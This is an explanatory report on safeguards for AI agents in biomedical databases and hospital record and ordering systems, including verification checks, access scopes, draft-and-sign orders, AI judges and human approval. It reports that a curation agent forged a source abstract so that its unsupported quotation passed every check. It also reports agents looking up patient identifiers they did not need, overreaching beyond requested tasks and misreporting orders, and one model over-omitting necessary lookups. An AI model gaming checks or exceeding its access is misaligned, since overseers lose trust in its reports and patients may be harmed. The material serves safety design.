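> score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

An agent that cites one retracted paper among 500 citations scores 0.998, but that paper could be the evidence for a drug dose. A database should therefore hold back every new entry that relies on a retracted paper, however high the agent's average score is. A curator can still approve a citation that documents the retraction.

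### Rules for writing to a shared database

The Monarch Initiative, a consortium that connects data on genes and diseases, lets agents draft and revise entries in its Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base (DisMech). The database explains how more than 1,600 disorders develop. The consortium's paper *Agentic Biomedical Curation* objects to "human-in-the-loop" as a safety rule because the phrase doesn't specify what the reviewer must check. A curator who receives fluent text faster than anyone can compare it with the sources will end up approving work without verifying it.

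In DisMech, people write the rules that every entry must meet. An agent has to submit a structured record instead of free text. Evidence in the record can include a paper's identifier, an exact quotation, whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and the type of study. Some older entries lack some of these details.

Three automatic checks, none of which uses a language model, then examine the record. One checks its structure and whether its values are permitted. Another compares each medical term with an official vocabulary. For example, it rejects the code HP:0001324 when it is labelled "Hypotonia", because that code means "Muscle weakness". The last check searches for the quotation in a stored copy of the source and requires an exact match. This sometimes rejects a genuine quotation because of a stray space, but it prevents an agent from presenting a paraphrase as a quotation.

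Other questions remain matters of editorial policy:

| Possible error | How DisMech handles it |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't exist | Software fails to retrieve it |
| The quotation isn't in the paper | Exact text match |
| The quotation is real but doesn't support the claim | AI and human review |
| The paper links a symptom to a disease but doesn't say how common it is | Editorial rule, AI review and human judgement |
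| The agent labels an animal study as human evidence | Fixed options, editorial rule and AI review |

The AI reviewer only gives advice, but a failed required check blocks the change. Some scheduled updates can enter the database automatically once they pass these checks, so a real but irrelevant quotation could get in without a person reading it. Skipping human review seems hard to justify for a new claim about a disease, though it may be reasonable for a formatting correction.

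The checks also depend on the stored copies of the sources being genuine. One agent proposed a quotation that wasn't in the stored abstract. It had been told to resolve the failed check, so it created a false copy of the abstract that contained the quotation, and all three checks passed. The project now forbids agents to edit these copies and checks their format, but a well-made forgery could still get through. Some agent setups don't block agents from writing to the folder that holds the copies. Only the download program should be able to write there, just as a permission gate should keep approvals where the agent can't alter them.

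The project has not yet measured how many errors its checks catch. It plans to plant known errors in correct entries and compare the automatic checks with AI and expert review. Until then, the design's main advantage is that it gives the reviewer the manageable task of judging whether a specific passage supports a specific claim.

### Asking when information is missing

An agent may also fill a gap by guessing. PoSyMed, a platform for analysing biological data, has a rule against this. If a required input is missing, the agent asks the user a precise question and halts until it gets an answer (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026, *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed*). The team tested the agent on 120 questions, plus 30 for which it could ask for clarification. The final answers were of high quality with all four models tested, but that doesn't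 establish that the agent stopped every time it should have.

### From a proposed statement to an accepted entry

Suppose a curator asks an agent to record which gene causes Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. DisMech's *Marfan Syndrome* already has such an entry. The steps below show how an entry like this could pass through the safeguards, not how DisMech actually made it.

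1. The reading agent searches PubMed for "FBN1 Marfan syndrome". If a patient's case prompted the question, the query leaves out the patient's age, hospital and exact variant.
2. The agent fills in a record with the disease, the gene FBN1, its identifier hgnc:3603, the paper's identifier PMID:8180508 and a quotation. It marks the evidence as "SUPPORT" and "Human clinical".
3. Software checks the record's structure and confirms that hgnc:3603 is the official identifier for FBN1.
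4. The download program retrieves the abstract, and software looks for the quotation, which includes "the FBN1 gene on chromosome 15, has been identified as the defective gene". It would reject "FBN1 mutations cause Marfan syndrome", although that is a fair paraphrase.
5. Software checks whether the journal has retracted the paper. This step is an addition to DisMech's three checks.
6. A curator reads the quotation, agrees that it supports the statement and accepts the entry.

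The curator can also compare the statement with an independent source. GenCC's *FBN1* page, which collects expert classifications of the gene, lists the gene's link with Marfan syndrome as definitive. The page has submissions for both dominant and recessive inheritance, and the quotation mentions neither. If the agent had added "dominant" to the record, every automatic check could have passed, but the curator should have asked for another passage to support it.

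If the journal later retracted the paper, a repeat check would flag the entry for the curator. DisMech lists eight references for this part of the disease process, so the curator could remove the retracted paper and keep the statement if the others supported it.

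## How are agents limited inside patient records and ordering systems?

A hospital's EHR limits what each staff member can open and change. A nurse can record a temperature but usually can't prescribe, and a billing clerk may see diagnosis codes but not therapy notes. The hospital attaches these limits to user accounts, so what an agent can do depends mostly on whose account it uses.

### Whose account the agent uses

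Suppose Dr Patel's clinic has an agent that looks for overdue warfarin tests. The easiest arrangement is to let it log in as Dr Patel. It can then open every chart she can open and sign any order she can sign, including one for opioids. Her name appears on everything the agent does, so nobody can later tell its actions from hers. The agent can also bypass any approval step, because the login it uses to draft an order can also sign it.

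With delegated access, the agent gets a separate credential that lets it act for Dr Patel. Its rights are the overlap between two lists, which the symbol ∩ stands for:

> agent's rights = what the doctor may do ∩ what the task needs

An agent that finds overdue tests for Dr Patel can't prescribe, even though she may, because the task doesn't require it. If she doesn't have access to records from the psychiatric unit, the agent can't open them either.

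The agent can also have its own account, called a service account. This suits work that runs when no clinician is logged in, such as a nightly search of the charts of all the clinic's warfarin patients. But the account may have access to more charts than any one staff member does, so someone without access to a chart could learn its contents by asking the agent.

| | Clinician's login | Delegated access | Own account |
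|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the clinician can | The part of the clinician's access that the task needs | Whatever the hospital grants, often for many patients |
| Name in the record | Clinician only | Clinician and agent, if the EHR stores both | Agent, plus the requester if the hospital adds one |
| When access ends | The clinician's account closes or the password changes | The credential expires or the clinician loses access | Somebody closes the account |

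The name on an entry in a patient record doesn't show how much of the entry came from AI. *AGENT-O* (2026), a proposed format for describing healthcare agents, points to a guide for marking AI-influenced data and their origin. The guide comes from HL7, the organisation behind the main health-data standards.

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 250 American health leaders for Imprivata. The results, which Imprivata published on 15 September 2026, give a rough idea of current practice. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of the surveyed organisations run their clinical agents under delegated clinician identity, 16% use only service accounts, and 46% use a mixture. These figures don't show how many of the delegated agents have all of a clinician's rights, which matters more for safety.

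The most quoted result in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) is that 72% of the organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". This is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show how many agents lack approval. Agents were already in production at 28% of the organisations. Although 86% of the leaders were confident that they could control what agents do, only 17% thought their existing identity systems were adequate without changes.

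Imprivata sells access-control products, including one that gives agents managed identities and short-lived credentials, so it benefits if hospitals find these results alarming. Brinsa also notes that the published method omits the response rate and the questionnaire. In a different survey, reported by TechTarget in *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*, nearly half of healthcare respondents said their organisations register and authorise AI identities separately from human ones. The two surveys used different questions, and neither involved inspecting any hospital's accounts.

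### A former doctor's calendar

A breach can happen without hacking when nobody remembers to end old access. On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital held a virtual meeting about liver patients, and Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded it.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) traces the bot's access to the meeting back to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, contrary to hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device 15 months after leaving, it found the meeting link in his calendar.

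The recording included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. The tool then automatically emailed a summary and access to the transcript. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital later blocked such tools on its own network, but this probably would not have stopped this bot, which relied on a former employee's device and account. The commissioner's office made some more promising recommendations, including a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant and an audit of whether departing staff lose all access, including calendar invitations. It also told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly to delete the data. The hospital had asked only the former physician, who never replied.

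Otter.ai only made recordings and sent email, but a clinical agent with leftover access might change records. Credentials that expire automatically reduce this risk because nobody has to remember to revoke them. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*).

### What a data standard can and can't restrict

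FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard that divides a patient's record into typed entries. A laboratory result is an Observation, a test order is a ServiceRequest and a prescription is a MedicationRequest. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, connects applications to these records. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (2025), a system that answers clinicians' questions from patient data, uses SMART on FHIR to authenticate users and authorise access through OAuth 2.0, which gives an application a temporary token instead of the user's password.

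The token carries scopes, which are short codes for what the application may do. A scope names whose data the application can reach, the type of entry, and the operations, where "c" means create, "r" read and "s" search:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | Reading and searching one selected patient's observations |
| user/Observation.rs | The same for every patient whose record the logged-in user may open |
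| system/Observation.rs | The same with no user logged in, for the patients the hospital has authorised |
| patient/ServiceRequest.c | Creating test orders and referrals for one selected patient |

When Dr Patel's agent works on one case, the "patient" form is the safest. The nightly search needs the "system" form, which gives the agent access to many records.

Scopes work well for keeping an agent out of other patients' charts or making it read-only, but they can't restrict access by purpose. An agent that needs a patient's clotting results gets a scope for observations, which also covers an HIV test. Some servers accept filters that narrow the scope to laboratory results, but these still include the HIV test. A scope for creating prescriptions has no dose limit, so it permits 400 units of a drug as well as 40. Scopes also can't require the agent to check kidney function before prescribing,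 or limit a test to once a month.

The hospital therefore needs a further permission check on requests that the scopes allow. Agents outside medicine have the same problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the permissions in two common agent protocols as coarse and contrasts them with research systems that tie authority to one specific operation. One such system also tracks session history and a budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions.

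An agent with the right scopes can still misread what it finds. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that search charts, gives the example of a MedicationRequest, which shows that somebody requested a drug but not that the patient received it. Similarly, an Observation with the status "entered-in-error" is not a negative result. An agent that confuses an order with a dose could tell a doctor that a patient has already had a vaccine that was only ordered.

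### Looking up more than the task needs

Early work on access rules for hospital agents focused on whether the user was entitled to the data. *GuardAgent* (2024) introduced EICU-AC, a benchmark for access control in healthcare agents. It used a second agent to check the healthcare agent against privacy rules written in ordinary language, so that developers didn't have to program new safeguards into every agent. This addresses unauthorised users, but an agent working for an authorised doctor can still open data that the task doesn't require.

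In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested how agents handle patient identifiers in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patient records. The agents had a tool that returned direct identifiers, but in most of the trials of interest they could answer the clinical question without it. The team planted a unique string in each record to see whether retrieved identifiers reached the final answer, and gave the agents privacy policies of four strengths. The table shows how often the agents looked up identifiers they didn't need.

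| Model | Weakest policy | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.8% to 96.9% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The team tested the last two models with fewer phrasings, so the comparison between models is only approximate. But the differences are large enough that a hospital can't assume two models will behave alike when given the same tools.

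Models looked up identifiers most often when the user falsely claimed that somebody had approved the workflow. Under the three stronger policies, the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen models did so in 43% to 76% of trials in which the user made this claim without evidence, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% of trials in which the user only asked the clinical question. The trials didn't include instructions planted in documents.

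Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of these lookups left no identifier in the final answer, so a hospital that inspects only answers would miss them and also needs a log of tool calls. The extra data had no clear benefit, since answers were about as complete without it.

Too much caution is a problem too. Under the second-strictest policy, Claude Opus 4.8 omitted 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks did require.

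Lee and colleagues then tested a gate that allowed or blocked lookups DeepSeek had proposed. When DeepSeek judged its own lookups, the gate allowed 12 of 1,356 unnecessary ones and blocked 48 of 3,832 necessary ones. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, it allowed no unnecessary lookups and blocked 22 necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no errors, but that was almost guaranteed because the rule used the same labels that defined the correct answer. To use such a rule, a clinic would first have to decide which of its tasks need identifiers. That seems easy enough for routine tasks such as finding overdue tests, and the clinic could then leave the identifier tool out of them altogether.

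The American privacy law HIPAA generally limits access to the minimum necessary information but exempts treatment, so an unnecessary lookup isn't always illegal. The study applied a stricter standard that a hospital might choose for its agents.

### Draft and sign

For orders, the usual safeguard is a draft that a clinician signs, although Utah has begun to let software renew some prescriptions without a signature. Suppose a hospital patient has a potassium level of 3.1 mmol/L, which is low, and an agent proposes 40 mEq of potassium by mouth. A careful version of draft-and-sign would work like this:

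1. The agent reads the potassium result, kidney function, current medicines and pending orders.
2. It creates a draft. Its credential doesn't allow it to release orders, so the pharmacy receives nothing yet.
3. The doctor's screen shows the exact change next to the dated results that bear on it, taken from the record and not from the agent's summary.
4. The doctor signs with a login that the agent can't use. If the doctor reduces the dose to 20 mEq, the signature applies to 20 mEq.
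5. The EHR checks for relevant changes, such as a newer potassium result, and uses a digest to confirm that it is releasing the version the doctor signed.
6. The EHR confirms that the order exists, and the agent reports this status instead of assuming success.

The check in step 5 has to come before the change. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for testing safety tools, includes a case in which a user asks an agent to record a positive Covid-19 status "based on confirmed lab results". The tool makes the change and reports success, but adds in the same reply that the status is unverified and that another laboratory record is negative. By then, staff may already be moving the patient to an isolation room.

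Without step 6, an agent might resend an order that had already gone through. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), which tests how clinical agents recover from faulty tools, includes two kinds of timeout that give the same error message, though the server has saved the change in only one of them. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department, the ordering tool can't recognise a repeat, so a retry can silently create a duplicate. A real ordering system should give each signed order a unique number and accept that number only once.

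### What it takes to spot an unsafe order

Clinicians who sign agents' drafts can expect many bad ones. In the PhysicianBench tests by Liu and colleagues, even the best model completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studied which information helps language models find errors when they act as reviewers.

Ghafouri's study started from MedAgentBench, 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a test EHR with 100 de-identified patients. Two open models worked through these tasks and 15 added ones, and the benchmark's grader accepted 48% and 45% of their runs. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, some scripted, and made 416 copies with one error in each. The errors included another patient's number, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check, and a report of an order that the agent never placed.

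Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The score below is the share of faulty runs they flagged minus the share of matching correct runs they flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| What the judge could see | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
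| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The final answer alone did not help judges find errors. The EHR's responses improved accuracy on correct runs the most overall, because they let a judge compare an order with the actual laboratory result. The agent's reasoning didn't help, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. Doctors may not react as these models did, but the result is a good reason to put the original data above the agent's explanation on the signing screen.

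The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. An agent can therefore score well on such a benchmark despite unsafe habits, especially if the skipped check would usually have given a normal result. Medical training didn't necessarily make models better judges. MedGemma, a medical model, judged less well than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

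Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. That figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because many of the planted errors broke the checker's own rules on patient identity, required tests, doses and reported values. Only 12 of the errors were in the most severe category, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings. The test server never saved orders, so the study measured the detection of dangerous proposals rather than harm to patients.

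### Building clinical rules into the software

Somebody has to write the rules for a rule-based checker, and medicine has thousands of them. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a paper by Zheng, Chua and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the VLDB database conference, proposes a general method in which software would translate each request into a plan of database queries, model calls and checks before running anything. A compiler similarly translates a program and rejects some errors before the program starts.

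The main example is a tumour board, a meeting where specialists choose cancer treatments. Someone asks the agent which drugs could treat a patient whose colorectal cancer has spread and has an activating mutation in the gene KRAS. A language model might suggest cetuximab, which guidelines rule out for tumours with such mutations.

Under the proposal, the plan first fetches the mutation and the patient's medicines, using only the records the agent may access. A language model then drafts possible treatments. Before the board sees them, the software compares each one with a list of forbidden combinations. It finds the KRAS mutation paired with cetuximab's drug class, replaces the recommendation with a warning, and logs the event. The board receives a file showing the records and rules behind each suggestion, and the chair signs the file.

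This approach could express limits that a SMART scope can't. For example, if a patient's kidney function is below a threshold, one of the paper's rules forbids a standard dose of any drug that the kidneys clear. The software has to check the proposed order against the latest laboratory result to apply this rule. The planner could also reject a series of queries that are each permitted but together reveal data that a hospital's policy protects.

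Zheng and colleagues distinguish hard rules, which the software should enforce, from softer guidance that a clinician may override by signing and giving a reason. The distinction is sensible, because patients who have run out of standard treatments sometimes need something outside the guidelines. But the paper is slightly unclear about the tumour-board case. It classes such contraindications as hard rules, which means the software should block the recommendation, but in the example the software only replaces it with a warning. A warning is probably enough for a draft that specialists will discuss, but if the agent can place orders, the hospital would have to choose between warning and blocking.

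The authors have not built the system, so the proposal is untested. They suggest starting with one type of rule and one signed file on real hospital work, then measuring what it costs and what it catches. They also want to run each set of rules on data from past patients to count wrongful refusals and permissions.

The cetuximab rule would be a good first candidate because it already has an exception. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration approved cetuximab with the drug adagrasib for some patients with previously treated colorectal cancer and a KRAS G12C mutation. Software that forbids cetuximab for every KRAS mutation would block an approved treatment for these patients.

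## Does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person approving or rejecting a proposed action. A permission gate can ensure that the agent does exactly what a doctor approved, but not that the doctor was right to approve it. In studies of doctors and of people supervising agents, reviewers caught some mistakes but missed many others.

Two tendencies make human review less reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, and it can affect even a doctor with plenty of time for a single case. Approval fatigue is the tendency to answer requests less carefully as they become more frequent.

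### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested whether doctors notice errors planted in an AI's advice. 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but didn't have to. Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

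Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its first-choice diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the others.

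According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses in the group given faulty advice may have come from doctors who never looked at it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

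Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures can't be applied directly to practice, because a clinic would probably soon stop trusting a real product that made so many errors.

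*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial with real patients. A chatbot prepared material before patients saw a specialist, and the researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied its assessments. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were barely distinguishable, statistically, from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis didn't test whether the doctors would have caught a planted error.

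### Warnings that doctors override

Hospitals have a lot of experience with software that interrupts doctors. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, the EHR shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Doctors gave each alert less attention when they received more of them per patient visit.

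Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. At one large hospital in the same review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later classed as clinically insignificant. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure treatment in kidney disease. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are all sensible reasons. Some alerts also appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears if doctors open a patient's list of home medicines before the pharmacist has finished with it, and tells them to verify the medicines.

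Overriding alerts can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who are used to false alarms may overlook a true one.

Clinicians respond better to well-targeted alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had previously received such a drug and 96% of the rest. This suggests they used what they knew about the patient instead of responding automatically.

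A doctor may find it even easier to approve an agent's request without checking it than to dismiss an alert. An alert is at least a sign that something may be wrong, but an ordinary approval request looks the same whether or not the agent's proposal is sound.

### Doctors who review an AI's work before release

Google has tested this kind of review with AMIE, an experimental medical AI that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which AMIE was not allowed to give patients a diagnosis or personal advice. It drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient, and a doctor read both alongside the full transcript. The doctor could edit either draft before authorising the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

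Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The overseeing doctors didn't know who or what had carried out each interview.

The overseeing doctors authorised AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They spent about 40% less time than doctors had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study. Independent physicians rated the combined result favourably in 68.3% of AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% and 43.3% for the two human groups.

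The evidence that the review itself improved anything is weaker. AMIE sometimes got facts wrong. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that the overseeing doctors consistently corrected such factual errors. But their edits raised the rated quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and lowered it in 21.7%. Independent physicians approved of the overseeing doctor's final decision in only half of cases, and their usual complaint was about the editing.

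The overseeing doctors had little room to improve on AMIE's diagnoses, since its first diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of scenarios. The raters and the doctors may also have had different ideas about what a note is for. Still, doctors can make correct work worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics. One suggested reason is that highly trained experts tend to distrust advice from software even when it is more accurate than they are.

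AMIE has since interviewed 100 real patients at a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). A doctor watched every chat live and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No doctor had to stop a chat. Afterwards, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

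The study shows that close supervision is feasible, but not how well the supervisors detected problems, because nobody deliberately introduced any for them to find. It also excluded emergencies and mental health complaints. Having one doctor watch each chat saves no doctor time.

Review has a better record with clinical notes. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 41% of those who used AI note-takers said they corrected nearly all the notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospital pilots also edited almost every AI-drafted reply to a patient before sending it.

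One likely reason for the difference is that a GP can check a note against their own memory of the conversation, whereas a doctor approving an order that an agent wrote after searching years of records has no such memory.

### People who supervise agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

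One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on actions a language model had flagged. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Arrangement | People | Overreach requests that people approved | Overreach actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
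| Model flags actions for the person | 44 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules first | 35 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant referred most decisions to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had explicitly approved 133. Almost half of the group approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. People in all three groups still felt they had a lot of control.

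Yan can't say why the third group approved more, partly because its members saw only the requests their own rules sent them. The second group's result is a clearer warning to agent designers that choosing the right requests doesn't help much if the person can't see what is wrong with them. The model flagged ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, so most of the requests were for things the user had never asked for. People still approved almost half of these.

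Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% approved a public post about the trip. No real money or data was at stake, and people in this group averaged about eight seconds per decision.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 professional software developers who use agents at work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at riskier requests, where an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges.

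Users approve 93% of the permission requests from the coding agent Claude Code, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. This figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests may have been fine. The agreement rates from Utah's prescribing pilot have the same limitation. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals. If a tired developer clicks "allow" 50 times without reading, the software may treat those clicks as a preference for allowing such actions automatically.

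#### What the approval screen shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice lines into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

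Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's limits. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
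| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People made better decisions when they saw more evidence, but they took longer and refused a few more harmless requests. It is uncertain whether the fourth screen was better than the third, since the plausible range runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the fourth screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. That screen was no better than the full log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

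Hossain and colleagues then tested software that traced where the data in each file came from and blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone. It reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When software can determine whether an action breaks a limit, blocking the action seems much safer than asking a person.

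### How far this applies to clinicians

The percentages from these agent studies shouldn't be applied to doctors. The volunteers had no professional responsibility for the result and no training in the subject. A pharmacist is far more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a member of the public is to notice a suspicious file. Developers can often restore an earlier version of their work, so they may be more relaxed than a doctor would be about a drug order.

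The general pattern probably carries over to clinics, because the mammography experiment and the alert studies found similar behaviour among trained clinicians. Clinics may do worse in one respect. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, but a clinic would be unlikely to keep using an agent with such a record, and people get used to approving requests when errors are rare.

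Medical knowledge also helps reviewers less in catching overreach than in catching clinical errors. If a doctor asks an agent to order a clotting test and it adds a cholesterol test, the doctor may approve both because the extra test is medically reasonable, without noticing that they hadn't asked for it.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to reduce routine administration but add the burden of monitoring and verification. They were mostly talking about future systems. Direct evidence is scarce, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of AI diagnostic support have used written cases or structured tasks. None of the studies described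 here followed clinicians as they approved an agent's real orders over several weeks.

### How many errors get through

An illustrative calculation shows why the catch rate matters. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them contain an error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 4 through, while one who catches 40% lets 12 through.

Reviewers also refuse correct proposals. If the first reviewer refuses 5% of the 980 correct ones, that makes 49 unnecessary refusals, about three for every error caught. Some patients will wait longer for a test or drug they need as a result.

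Spending 30 seconds on each of 1,000 proposals takes more than eight hours. In the same time, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each of the 100 riskiest and let the rest go ahead. The result then depends on how many of the errors are among those 100:

> errors that get through = E × (1 − s × c)

Here E is the number of errors, s is the share of those errors that are in reviewed proposals, and c is the share of errors in reviewed proposals that the reviewer catches.

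| Arrangement | Errors among reviewed proposals | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything carefully | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Review everything in a hurry | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Review the riskiest tenth, scored well | 15 | 80% | 8 |
| Review a tenth, scored no better than chance | 2 | 80% | about 18 |
| Review a tenth, scored so badly that it contains no errors | 0 | 80% | 20 |

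With these catch rates, careful review of a tenth catches more errors than hurried review of everything only if that tenth contains more than half of the errors. The count also doesn't account for how serious the errors are. If the scoring is good, the five errors that nobody reviews may be minor.

Risk scores can go wrong in predictable ways. A score based on the type of order would rate a routine blood test as safe even when the agent has picked the wrong patient. An agent that scores its own proposals will rate a dangerous dose as ordinary if it has overlooked a kidney result. Reviewers would then see 100 proposals with hardly any errors and might conclude the agent is very reliable.

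A clinic can guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of the proposals that scored low. If the scoring is no better than chance, a sample of 50 from the other 900 will contain one error on average, compared with about 0.3 if the scoring is good. The clinic would therefore need several batches of 1,000 to notice the difference.

### What makes review more effective

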